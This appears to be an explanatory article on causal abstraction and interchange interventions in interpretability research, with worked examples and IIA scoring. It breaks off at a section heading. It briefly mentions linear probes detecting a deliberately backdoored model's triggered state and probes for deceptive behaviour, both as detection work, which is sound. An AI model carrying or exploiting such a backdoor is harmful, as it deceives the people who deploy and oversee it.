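# Causal abstraction and interchange interventions: testing high-level summaries of what a neural network computes

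## Neural networks, causal models and interventions

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing explanations of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Each explanation is a summary in the form of a small causal model, with a few named variables that are each matched to some part of the network. The main experimental tool is the interchange intervention, in which an experimenter takes an internal value that the network computed on one input, inserts it into the run on another input, and compares the resulting output with what the summary predicts.

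Researchers now use the framework mostly in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their behaviour. The underlying theory is more general and concerns when a coarse causal description of a system is faithful to a finer one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) also cites applications to weather patterns and human brains.

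### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds up the results, and usually applies a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes along the way, called activations, vary with the input. A neuron is a slot that holds one activation. A layer with 4,000 neurons produces 4,000 activations, which together define a point in a 4,000-dimensional space called the activation space.

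Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something from it, and adds the result back. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer ℓ performs two additions:

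$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$

$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream that enters the layer. The attention step (Attn) mostly moves and combines information between token positions. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The equations leave out some rescaling steps. If we apply the equations layer by layer from the bottom of the network, the stream at layer ℓ is the vector for the original token plus the outputs of all the attention and MLP steps so far.

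Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, a quantity that an early layer writes there can remain for a much later layer to use. Ten components can also each contribute a little to the same quantity, with later layers responding only to the total. No single component then holds the quantity, so it is hard to say where the network keeps it.

### Why researchers look for subspaces

Many neurons respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, and changing such a neuron affects the network's behaviour on all of them. This property, called polysemanticity, often makes it hard to understand a network by working out what each neuron stands for. A popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions, so that features must share neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains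 a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Even without crowding, a feature in the residual stream may lie along any direction. Inside an MLP, the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units. No operation singles out individual coordinates of the residual stream in this way, so one could rotate the coordinates, adjust the neighbouring weights to match, and keep the same computation.

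For example, suppose a layer has two neurons with activations $a$ and $b$, and the network stores one quantity, $S$, as $a + b$ and another, $Z$, as $a - b$. If $S$ and $Z$ are both 3, then $a$ is 3 and $b$ is 0. Neither activation alone determines $S$ or $Z$, and changing either one alone changes both quantities. But raising both activations by 3, to 6 and 3, changes $S$ from 3 to 9 and leaves $Z$ at 3, so the direction in which both activations rise equally encodes $S$.

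A subspace is a set of such directions and may not line up with any neuron, so interpretability researchers look for the subspace that encodes a quantity. They usually assume the relevant directions are straight lines and are the same for every input. Barez and colleagues treat that assumption as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, including features that several subspaces encode jointly.

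### Causal models and interventions

Geiger and colleagues define a deterministic causal model, in which chance plays no part, as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism. A mechanism is a function that gives a variable's value from the values of the other variables. Strictly, it may take every variable as an argument, including its own, but in the models that matter here it depends on only a few. One variable is a parent of another if changing it, with everything else held fixed, can change what the other's mechanism returns. When these dependencies contain no loops, the inputs determine the value of every variable, and the model has exactly one solution.

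A three-line program is already such a model:

```
read X, Y, Z
S = X + Y
T = S + Z
```

The input variables X, Y and Z are whole numbers from 0 to 9. S is an intermediate variable and T is the output. On the input (1, 2, 3), S is 3 and T is 6.

An intervention fixes a variable by replacing its mechanism with a constant and leaving the other mechanisms unchanged. If S is fixed at 9 on the same input, the second line no longer has any effect, X and Y remain 1 and 2, and the third line works as before and returns 12. No ordinary run of the program combines X = 1, Y = 2 and S = 9. The intervention is informative because it separates S from the variables that normally determine it. Fixing T at 12 leaves S at 3, because T does not influence S.

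This asymmetry is the core of the interventionist account of causation in philosophy of science, on which correlation is not enough for causation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) write that X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed.

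Interventions can also distinguish between programs that give the same answer on every input, which ordinary testing cannot do. For example, a rival program that first adds Y and Z and then adds X matches the original on all 1,000 possible inputs. But fixing the intermediate sum at 9 on the input (1, 2, 3) makes the original return 12 and the rival return 10.

A neural network fits the same definition. Its variables are its inputs, activations and outputs. The mechanism of a neuron is the weighted sum and non-linear function that produce its activation. Within a single pass, layers depend only on earlier ones, so there are no loops. An experimenter intervenes by running the network up to the chosen layer, overwriting an activation with another number, and running the remaining layers as usual. The same procedure works for the whole residual stream at one token position or, after a change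 of coordinates like the one in the two-neuron example, for a single subspace.

An experimenter can record every variable in a neural network and set any of them to an exact value, which few other sciences allow. Neuroscientists, for example, intervene with drugs, genetic knockouts, or light on specially modified cells, and they observe only part of what follows. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method to neural networks, points out that this full access removes the usual difficulty of causal inference, which is that some variables cannot be observed.

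In one sense, the weights of any network are already a complete causal explanation of it. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, a plain-language introduction to the framework, calls this something of a paradox, because one can walk through every operation and still not know whether the model is robust to a certain kind of input, treats groups fairly, or is safe to deploy. Answering these questions requires a description with far fewer variables, and the difficulty is showing that such a description is true of the network.

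### Readable but unused

Probing is the older way to look for a quantity inside a network, and it takes less work. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input (a part of speech, say, or a sum) from the network's activations. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. If the probe predicts well on new inputs, researchers can decode the property from the activations, but this does not show that the network uses the property.

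An appendix to the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues gives a clean counterexample. Their network adds three numbers and has three hidden neurons, here labelled A, B and C. Neuron A computes X + Y, neuron B computes X + Y + Z, and neuron C copies Z. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is simply whatever B holds. Working through the input (1, 2, 3) gives the following:

| Hidden neuron | Activation | What a probe reads from it | Output after fixing the neuron at 9 |
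|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | X + Y | 6 |
| B | 6 | X + Y + Z | 9 |
| C | 3 | Z | 6 |

A probe on neuron A recovers X + Y perfectly on every input, but the output stays at 6 whatever value an experimenter gives A. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With the right apparatus, someone might work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

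Mismatches between what probes can decode and what affects the output also seem to occur in networks that were not built to demonstrate them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, although overwriting those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, overwriting the object tokens flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count.

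*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model when it examined a probe for truthful and deceptive behaviour in a fact-checking task. The study decomposed the model's activations into a large set of candidate features. It ranked these by how heavily the probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's True/False answer was to them. Many of the features the probe relied on seemed to be readouts that did little to drive the answer, though a subset influenced both the probe and the answer.

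Probes are still useful. A probe used as an alarm may only need the information to be readable. Barez and colleagues describe simple linear probes that detected the triggered state of a deliberately backdoored model with an AUROC above 99% (a measure of how well a score separates two groups, where 50% is chance). For claims about how a network computes its answer, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises using probes only to generate hypotheses, then confirming those hypotheses by other means, such as causal interventions.

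Interventions also have limits. The simplest kind erases a quantity, for example by removing the component of the activations along a probe's direction. If behaviour then collapses, the erased information probably mattered, provided that the erasure damaged nothing else. If behaviour does not change, the information may still be in use, because the network can hold a second copy elsewhere. An intervention that changes the output shows that a location matters, but not what it represents. In the counting transformers, an influential token might carry the count itself or merely pass along an intermediate signal. Testing a prediction of the particular output that a particular change should produce would settle the matter. In the three-line program, fixing S at 9 should give 12, and an output of 11 would count against the account as much as an output of 6.

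### One algorithm or many heuristics

Such predictions are easiest to state when the network runs something like a short program, as some small networks appear to. Researchers have reverse-engineered toy models that do only modular arithmetic or integer addition, and in favourable cases the result looks like a single algorithm with identifiable steps.

Language models often look messier, even on simple arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) traced how several models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, they found a neuron that is highly active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and that raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. The researchers call this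 a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a partial rule that favours certain answers on certain inputs but cannot solve the task alone.

Partial rules can combine to produce a right answer. For example, if one rule favours results from 150 to 180 and another favours results ending in 8, together they leave 158, 168 and 178. A third rule that favours results below 165 leaves only 158. This process doesn't line up digits or borrow from the next column, and if one rule misfires, the answer can be wrong in a way that no subtraction algorithm would predict.

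People want short summaries of both kinds of network, but these are easy to invent. Geiger and colleagues warn against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. The network with neurons A, B and C shows how convincing a false story can be. The summary "It adds X and Y first, and then adds Z" matches every output of the network, and a probe even detects X + Y at neuron A. Only changing the value of A reveals that this summary is false.

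It is less clear what a true summary of the language model would be. "It computes the difference of the two numbers" describes the model's answers well enough, at least when they are correct. But if the difference exists inside the model only as the combined effect of many separate rules, a variable called "difference" stands for all of them at once. Experiments are needed to find out whether that collection of rules behaves like one variable when someone changes it.

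## Writing a summary as a causal model

To test the summary "it adds the first two numbers, then the third", someone first has to specify its variables, the values each can take, and what each depends on. The three-line program with S = X + Y and T = S + Z, where S ranges from 0 to 18, is one way to do this.

These choices imply claims about interventions. Changing Z must not change S, and once S is fixed, changing X or Y must not affect T. For each of the 1,000 inputs and each of the 19 values of S, the program outputs S + Z. This gives 19,000 predictions to test, whereas ordinary testing could check only 1,000.

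A network has activations but no variable labelled S, so the author must also say where S is and how to read it. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, which copy X, Y and Z, and an output neuron that adds them up. No single neuron holds X + Y, but the author can propose to read S by adding the activations of $h_1$ and $h_2$, and to read T from the output neuron.

### Two routes to the same state

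Whether the summary is true of this network depends on two translations. The first, τ, turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the summary. Here it keeps the inputs, sets S to $h_1 + h_2$, and sets T to the output. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the summary. For example, it turns fixing $h_1$ at 4 and $h_2$ at 5 into fixing S at 9.

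The summary is exact if intervening and then translating always gives the same result as translating and then intervening. On the input (1, 2, 3), the two routes go as follows:

1. Fix $h_1$ at 4 and $h_2$ at 5 in the network. The output neuron adds 4, 5 and 3 and returns 12. Translating this state gives S = 9 and T = 12.
2. Translate the intervention first, which gives S = 9. Run the summary with S fixed at that value. It returns T = 9 + 3 = 12.

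Geiger and colleagues write the condition as a single equation. With L for the network, H for the summary and i for an intervention on the network, it is:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Solve}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

$L_i$ is the network under the intervention, and Solve returns the values that all the variables then take. If the equation holds for every intervention that ω translates, H is an exact transformation of L. Feeding in an input also counts as an intervention, because it fixes the input variables, so the equation covers ordinary behaviour too. A single mismatch means that H is not an exact transformation, which is why researchers use graded versions of this condition for trained networks.

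### From exact transformation to constructive abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced exact transformations in 2017 for causal models that include probabilities. Their condition compares distributions over outcomes, whereas the equation above compares single states. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), Beckers and Halpern argue that this condition accepts pairs of models that nobody would call descriptions of the same thing. They tighten it in several steps, each in response to a counterexample.

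One counterexample uses two unrelated models. The only intervention allowed in either is to do nothing, and each model gives probability 1 to one setting of its background conditions. If τ maps every state of one model to the one state the other actually reaches, each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the match to hold for every probability distribution over the low-level model's background conditions.

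A second problem comes from choosing ω freely. Suppose $X_2$ copies $X_1$ in one model, and the two are independent in another. Experimenters may set $X_1$ in the first model, but in the second they may only set both variables to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, the models match under every pair, even though one contains a causal link that the other lacks.

The remedy is to let τ determine ω. An intervention on the network counts as fixing S at 9 only if the network states compatible with it translate into exactly those summary states in which S is 9. Fixing $h_1$ at 4 and $h_2$ at 5 meets this condition, but fixing only $h_1$ at 4 does not, because S could still be anything from 4 to 13. Those values are neither a single value nor the full range of S, so the intervention has no counterpart in the summary, and the summary makes no prediction about it.

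Beckers and Halpern also require every high-level state to be the translation of some low-level state. Otherwise an author could add a switch to the summary that is always on in practice, and invent any behaviour for when it is off. Their "strong" version further requires every intervention on the summary to correspond to one an experimenter could make at the low level.

High-level variables that share parts can fail this last requirement. Beckers and Halpern give the example of a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, where one variable counts the black pixels in the upper half and another counts those in the left half. The halves share a quarter of the grid, so the two counts can never differ by more than 2,500. So no change to the pixels can fix the first count and leave the second free to take any value.

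Constructive abstraction is a strong abstraction in which each high-level variable has its own non-empty group of low-level variables, no two groups overlap, and the value of each high-level variable depends only on its own group. Low-level variables outside every group are called unmapped components. The groups and the rules for reading values from them make up the alignment. Beckers and Halpern suspect that constructive abstraction will be the most common form in practice.

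Quantities that share neurons, such as $a + b$ and $a - b$, cannot be assigned to separate groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues therefore use an invertible function to re-express the activations in new coordinates, then group those coordinates instead.

### Dropping variables, merging variables, merging values

Geiger and colleagues prove that any alignment breaks down into three operations. They illustrate them on a small network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Its three hidden neurons, here called $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, and its output are:

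$$u_1 = \max(x_1 - x_2,\, 0) \qquad u_2 = \max(x_2 - x_1,\, 0)$$

$$u_3 = x_1 + x_2 \qquad \text{output} = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3)$$

On the input (7, 2), the hidden neurons hold 5, 0 and 9, and the output is 7.

Dropping $u_3$ connects its parents directly to its children. The output becomes half of $u_1 + u_2 + x_1 + x_2$, and its value on every input stays the same.

**Merging variables** combines the neurons $u_1$ and $u_2$ into one variable, U, whose value is the pair of their activations. On the input (7, 2), U is (5, 0). The model has fewer variables but has lost no detail about these two neurons.

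**Merging values** replaces several values of U with one coarser value. Geiger and colleagues keep only which of the two numbers is larger, so the summary becomes "It checks which number is larger and returns that one." One could instead keep the sum $u_1 + u_2$, which always equals the gap between the numbers. The summary is then "It adds the gap to the sum of the two numbers and halves the result."

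Both summaries give the right answer on every input. They come apart when an experimenter runs the network on (1, 2) and replaces U with the value it has on some other input:

| Input that supplies U | U | Network's output | Prediction of the "larger" summary | Prediction of the "gap" summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (7, 2) | (5, 0) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| (3, 2) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (2, 7) | (0, 5) | 4 | 2 | 4 |

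Geiger and colleagues present the "larger" summary as a constructive abstraction of this network, but as printed the example fails their own condition. In the first two rows, the summary's variable has the same value, "the first number is larger", yet the network returns 4 in one case and 2 in the other. The network passes on the size of the gap between the numbers and never uses their order by itself. Dropping variables and merging variables were both sound here, and only merging values went wrong.

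Merging too little is also a problem, though a milder one. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo about a bird trained to peck at anything red. Saying that the bird pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at a scarlet target too. A good choice of values therefore merges states exactly when they have the same effects.

Dropping variables can also conflict with Beckers and Halpern's strong version, in which fixing a dropped variable corresponds to doing nothing in the summary and so must leave every variable in the summary unchanged. Fixing $u_3$ changes the output, and so does fixing most later layers in a network, which summaries usually leave out. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) restates the theory using category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes compose. Its version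 of constructive abstraction requires agreement only for interventions on the groups that correspond to variables in the summary. This is closer to what experimenters do with networks, but it leaves the dropped parts untested.

### When many components may count as one variable

An aggregate variable results from merging variables and then merging values. Beckers and Halpern describe a vote with 99 voters and two advertisements that may influence them. The high-level model replaces the voters with three groups of 33 and records only how many in each group voted yes. It also replaces the total with a variable for which side won. Each group can vote in 2³³ ways, more than eight billion, and the merge reduces these to 34 possible counts.

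Lorenz and Tull check that this is a constructive abstraction. It is one because the total depends only on how many people voted yes. If one voter's ballot counted double, two voting patterns with the same count could produce different winners, so the counts alone would not determine the winner.

The equation requires states that share a high-level value to have the same effects on everything the summary describes, whatever the rest of the input is. Suppose two states of a group, $z$ and $z'$, both translate into S = 9. The network must match the summary with S fixed at 9 under either intervention, so the two interventions must agree on everything the summary describes.

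In the network that copies X, Y and Z, fixing $h_1$ and $h_2$ at either (4, 5) or (9, 0) gives an output of 12 when Z is 3. If the output neuron counted $h_2$ twice, the first pair would give 17 and the second would still give 12, so $h_1 + h_2$ would no longer be a legitimate variable, although $h_1 + 2h_2$ would be. An experimenter can run this check without knowing what the summary predicts for S = 9, by comparing the outputs from different states that should have the same value of S.

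This is a demanding requirement for the arithmetic heuristics in language models. A "difference" variable has the value 158 for both "226 − 68" and "300 − 142", although the two prompts probably activate different mixtures of partial rules. Giving them the same value is justified only if the later layers respond to both mixtures in the same way, including when an experimenter inserts either one into a run on a third prompt.

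### Checking only the states that inputs produce

Constructive abstraction covers every state an experimenter could put a group of neurons in. Activations are real numbers, so there are infinitely many of these states, and nobody can test them all. It may also be unclear which states should count as S = 9.

Interchange interventions avoid both problems by taking every value from an actual run of the network. Geiger and colleagues also build the reading rule from actual runs. They run the network on an input, record the group's activations, and label them with the value that the summary computes for that variable on the same input. A state that no input produces gets no label. If two inputs produce the same activations but different labels, the alignment fails before any activations are swapped.

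Geiger and colleagues use the example of a task with two pairs of shapes, where the right answer is True if both pairs match or if neither does. The summary has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and an output that compares the two. They hand-built a network in which four hidden neurons carry each intermediate variable. With three shapes there are nine possible first pairs, so the four neurons for that variable take at most nine of the infinitely many states that four real-valued activations could in principle take.

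The 81 inputs give 6,561 pairs of a base input (the one being run) and a source input (the one that supplies the internal value). Replacing both intermediate variables, each from its own source, gives 531,441 combinations. Their code confirms that the summary holds in every case.

Lorenz and Tull call the corresponding relation interchange abstraction. They show that it is the same as constructive abstraction, except that it considers only the states of a group that the network produces on some input. The restriction applies to each group separately, so a swap can still put S = 9 into a run where X is 1 and Y is 2, a combination that never occurs naturally.

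Because of this restriction, interchange abstraction gives no assurance about what a network does when its activations are pushed beyond their usual range. Suppose the output neuron in the copying network adds correctly as long as every activation is between 0 and 9, and returns 0 otherwise. No digit produces an activation outside that range, so the summary passes every interchange intervention. But an experimenter who sets $h_1$ to 12 and $h_2$ to −3 gets 0, where the reading rule $h_1 + h_2 = 9$ predicts 12 if Z is 3. This matters little to someone who wants to explain the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs, but a good deal to someone who plans to control a network by setting its activations outside that range.

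### Several summaries can fit the same network

The copying network satisfies the summary "it adds X and Y first". It also satisfies "it adds Y and Z first", with the sum read from $h_2$ and $h_3$, and "it adds X and Z first", with the sum read from $h_1$ and $h_3$. All three summaries are exact, and each can include an extra variable that carries the remaining number forward, so none has to leave out a hidden neuron. But the network adds all three numbers in one step, so no part of it corresponds to the word "first" in the original sentence.

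In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two binary inputs is 1. They searched this network in two directions.

In one direction, the researchers started with two candidate algorithms that build XOR from simpler logic gates, then searched the network for groups of neurons that could correspond to the intermediate gates. They counted an alignment as perfect if the network's output agreed with the candidate's after every interchange intervention. Both candidates had perfect alignments, with 159 in total after the researchers excluded those contained in larger ones.

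They also worked in the other direction, starting from parts of the network. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own and asked which logic gate each neuron in a subnetwork could stand for. The subnetworks had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

The ambiguity grew quickly with network size. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and that of subnetwork interpretations from 38 to 910,000. These medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

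Some of this ambiguity is less troubling than the totals suggest. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but several such explanations can be true together, as the copying network shows. XOR also allows only a weak test, since it has just four distinct inputs (apart from some added noise) and two possible outputs. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid subnetworks in the last few layers alone.

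They also doubt that a preference for simplicity would settle the matter, since it seems arbitrary to reject an algorithm because it needs one more neuron. One response they consider is to accept several explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. That seems reasonable for some purposes, but it means no single explanation can be called *the* algorithm. More algorithms also fit as the reading rule is given more freedom, and with no limits on that rule, almost any algorithm can fit.

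There is less room for ambiguity when the group of neurons is fixed, because swapping the whole group between two given inputs produces one output. Two summaries that predict different outputs for that swap cannot both be right about that group. A practical rule is to write down rival accounts of the same group before testing, and to choose inputs on which they disagree. Someone who chooses the summary and its location only after seeing the results can pick from hundreds of perfect fits, even in a network with six hidden neurons.

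Choosing the inputs takes some care. Suppose the claim is that a group holds X + Y. One rival says that it holds Y + Z, and another says that it already holds the final answer. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input, the accounts predict the following outputs after a swap:

| What the group holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 5, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 12 |
| Y + Z | 12 | 14 |
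| The final answer | 15 | 17 |

We cannot distinguish the first two accounts using the source (4, 5, 6), because X and Z both rise by 3 from the base. If we draw digits at random, X and Z change by the same amount in only 6.7% of base-source pairs, so testing random pairs would soon distinguish these accounts.

Competing accounts are harder to tell apart on yes-or-no tasks. One way to compute XOR is to work out "A or B" and then exclude the case where both are 1. Another is to work out "A but not B" and combine it with "B but not A". Suppose a group holds "A or B" on one account and "A but not B" on the other. The two accounts then predict the same output for 10 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source. A false account could therefore be right on most swaps, and only the other six pairs can show that it is false.

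## Swapping internal values between inputs and scoring the result

With a summary and an alignment written down, an experimenter can run the test. It has five steps:

1. Choose a base input and a source input.
2. Run the summary on the source and note the value of the variable being tested. Then run the summary on the base with the variable fixed at that value. The output is the prediction.
3. Run the network on the source and record the activations of the part aligned with the variable. Then run the network on the base with the recorded activations in place of its own, which researchers call patching.
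4. Compare the network's output with the prediction, and count the swap as a success if they agree.
5. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs and work out the share of successes.

### One swap by hand

Suppose a network adds three digits, and the summary is again S = X + Y followed by T = S + Z. The base is (2, 3, 4), which gives 9, and the source is (7, 1, 5), which gives 13. On the source, S is 8. With S fixed at 8, the summary returns 8 + 4 = 12 on the base.

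The experimenter now patches a group of neurons. The network's output depends on what that group carries:

| What the patched group carries | Output with source (7, 1, 5) | Output with source (3, 2, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 8 + 4 = 12 | 5 + 4 = 9 |
| Y + Z | 2 + 6 = 8 | 2 + 11 = 13 |
| The full sum | 13 | 14 |
| Nothing relevant | 9 | 9 |

The first source is a good choice because it gives a different output for each of the eight subsets of digits whose sum the group might carry. Between the base and this source, X rises by 5, Y falls by 2 and Z rises by 1, and every combination of these changes has a different total. An output of 11 would match none of these eight outputs.

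Swapping in values from the second source cannot distinguish a group that carries X + Y from one that carries nothing. X + Y is 5 on both inputs, so the summary predicts 9, and the network also returns 9 if the patch has no effect. The swap could still rule out the accounts in the second and third rows.

The third row also needs care, because if the experimenter patches an entire layer, the later layers receive nothing from the base and must return the source's answer. A summary whose only intermediate variable is the full sum can therefore pass at almost any layer. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers and then tested this summary on it. The summary scored 100% at every layer, including early ones where the network still held the three numbers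 separately.

### The formula

The share of successes is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it for a summary with one intermediate variable. In the notation used so far, their formula is:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\kappa\big(L_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)\big) = H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\Big]$$

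- $D$ is the set of input pairs, and $|D|$ is the number of pairs in it.
- $b$ is the base and $s$ is the source.
- $V$ is the variable being tested, and $\Pi(V)$ is the part of the network aligned with it.
- $H_{V \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the summary's output on the base when $V$ has the value it takes on the source.
- $L_{\Pi(V) \leftarrow s}(b)$ is the network's output on the base when $\Pi(V)$ has the activations it takes on the source.
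- $\kappa$ turns the network's raw output into an answer, usually by picking the most probable one.
- $\mathbb{1}[\ldots]$ is 1 if the equation in the brackets holds, and 0 otherwise.

Strictly, $D$ contains every ordered pair of inputs, which is a million pairs when each input is three digits. Researchers usually draw a random sample instead. With 1,000 independent pairs, an IIA near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points.

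The score should come from pairs that the experimenter did not use to find the aligned part. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines IIA as accuracy on new intervention data. But the main results in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, are scores on the training pairs.

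A network can be right on every ordinary input and still have an imperfect IIA. The 2022 paper gives a small example, a network that computes AND (1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise). Its two hidden neurons are:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

The network outputs True if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1, which happens only for the input (1, 1). The summary has one variable that copies the first input, aligned with $h_1$, and another that copies the second, aligned with $h_2$. The four inputs form 16 ordered pairs, and each pair gives one swap per variable, for a total of 32 swaps.

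Six of these swaps fail. For example, if the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), patching $h_1$ should give the network a 1 in both places, so the summary predicts True. But the patched activations are 0.45 and 0.5, which sum to 0.95, and the network outputs False. The IIA is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%.

### How many predictions change

Only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the network's answer, so comparing its ordinary, unpatched answers with the summary's predictions would already give a score of 24 out of 32, or 75%. The score of 81.25% is only 6.25 percentage points higher. This baseline, called the no-patch rate, should be reported with every IIA. It takes almost no extra computation because it needs only the network's ordinary outputs on the base inputs.

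Splitting the score by whether the swap should change the answer is even more informative. The AND network is right on 4 of the 8 swaps that should change the answer and 22 of the 24 that should not. Both failures in the second group have (1, 1) as the base, and the patch turns a True that should have stayed True into a False.

The no-patch rate depends heavily on how the experimenter picks the pairs. With three random digits, X + Y is the same in base and source 6.7% of the time, so a perfect adder that the patch does not affect would score 6.7%. If the experimenter picked sources with the same X + Y half the time, the same network would score at least 50%.

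It is better to keep both pairs whose predicted output changes and pairs whose predicted output stays the same, and to report a score for each kind. On a yes-or-no task, using only the first kind would give a score of 100% to a patch that reversed every answer, even if it should have left many answers unchanged in the other pairs.

### The number of possible answers

The adder has 28 possible answers, from 0 to 27, so a wrong account rarely predicts the right one by chance. If the same network output only whether the sum was odd or even, rival accounts would make the same prediction more often, as they did for XOR, and the no-patch rate over random pairs would rise from 6.7% to 50%.

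With so few possible answers, a patch that merely disrupts the network will often produce the predicted one. The no-patch rate does not measure this effect, so the experimenter should also report how often a random patch produces the predicted answer. A random patch overwrites an equally large, randomly chosen part of the same layer with that part's values from the source input.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, did this for Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked Alpaca to answer yes only if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. The researchers tested four summaries, all of which solve the task perfectly on paper:

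- **Left boundary:** one variable records whether the amount is above the lower limit.
- **Both boundaries:** a second variable records whether the amount is below the upper limit.
- **Mid-point:** a variable holds the middle of the range, and a later step compares the amount's distance from it with half the width of the range.
- **Bracket:** a variable holds the range itself.

For each summary, Wu and colleagues used a learned subspace and then replaced the learned directions with random ones. The last column below shows what share of the gap between the random patch's score and Alpaca's own accuracy the IIA covers. Wu and colleagues scale the colours of their charts in a similar way.

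| Summary | Random patch (approx.) | Best IIA | Share of the gap covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 50% | 90% | 114% |
| Both boundaries | 50% | 86% | 103% |
| Mid-point | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Bracket | 60% | 72% | 48% |

Relative to the baselines, the bracket summary covers less than half the gap and the two-boundary summary covers all of it, although their raw scores differ by only 14 points. The random patch does better on the last two summaries, which Wu and colleagues attribute to how often the swaps flip the expected answer. So 50% is not the right baseline for every yes-or-no task.

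They also tried to align the variables with the token just before the amount. In Alpaca, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so that token's position can't hold any information about the amount. A high score there would have suggested a fault in the method.

### Inputs the network gets wrong

Most summaries describe how to do a task correctly, so they predict correct answers. If the network makes mistakes that the summary does not model, some swaps will fail even when the summary correctly identifies the intermediate variable. The network's ordinary accuracy is therefore a rough ceiling on the IIA and should also be reported with it.

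IIA can exceed task accuracy. Alpaca's best IIA with the left-boundary summary was 90%, while its task accuracy was 85%. Wu and colleagues suggest that a patch sometimes puts the network in a better state than the base input did.

Experimenters can instead test only inputs that the network gets right. For Alpaca, this raised the best score for the two-boundary summary only slightly, from 86% to 88%. The score then doesn't cover the excluded inputs, so experimenters should report how many they excluded.

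Wu and colleagues also tested 1,000 inputs that Alpaca got wrong, and the best IIA was 71%. They take this as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these inputs and narrowly misses the right answer. That may be so, but the 71% should be compared with the no-patch rate on these inputs, not with Alpaca's accuracy of 0%. On a yes-or-no task, Alpaca's wrong answer on the base input matches the prediction whenever the swap should flip the correct answer. If 60% of the swaps should flip it, a patch that has no effect would score 60%.

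### Top answers or probabilities

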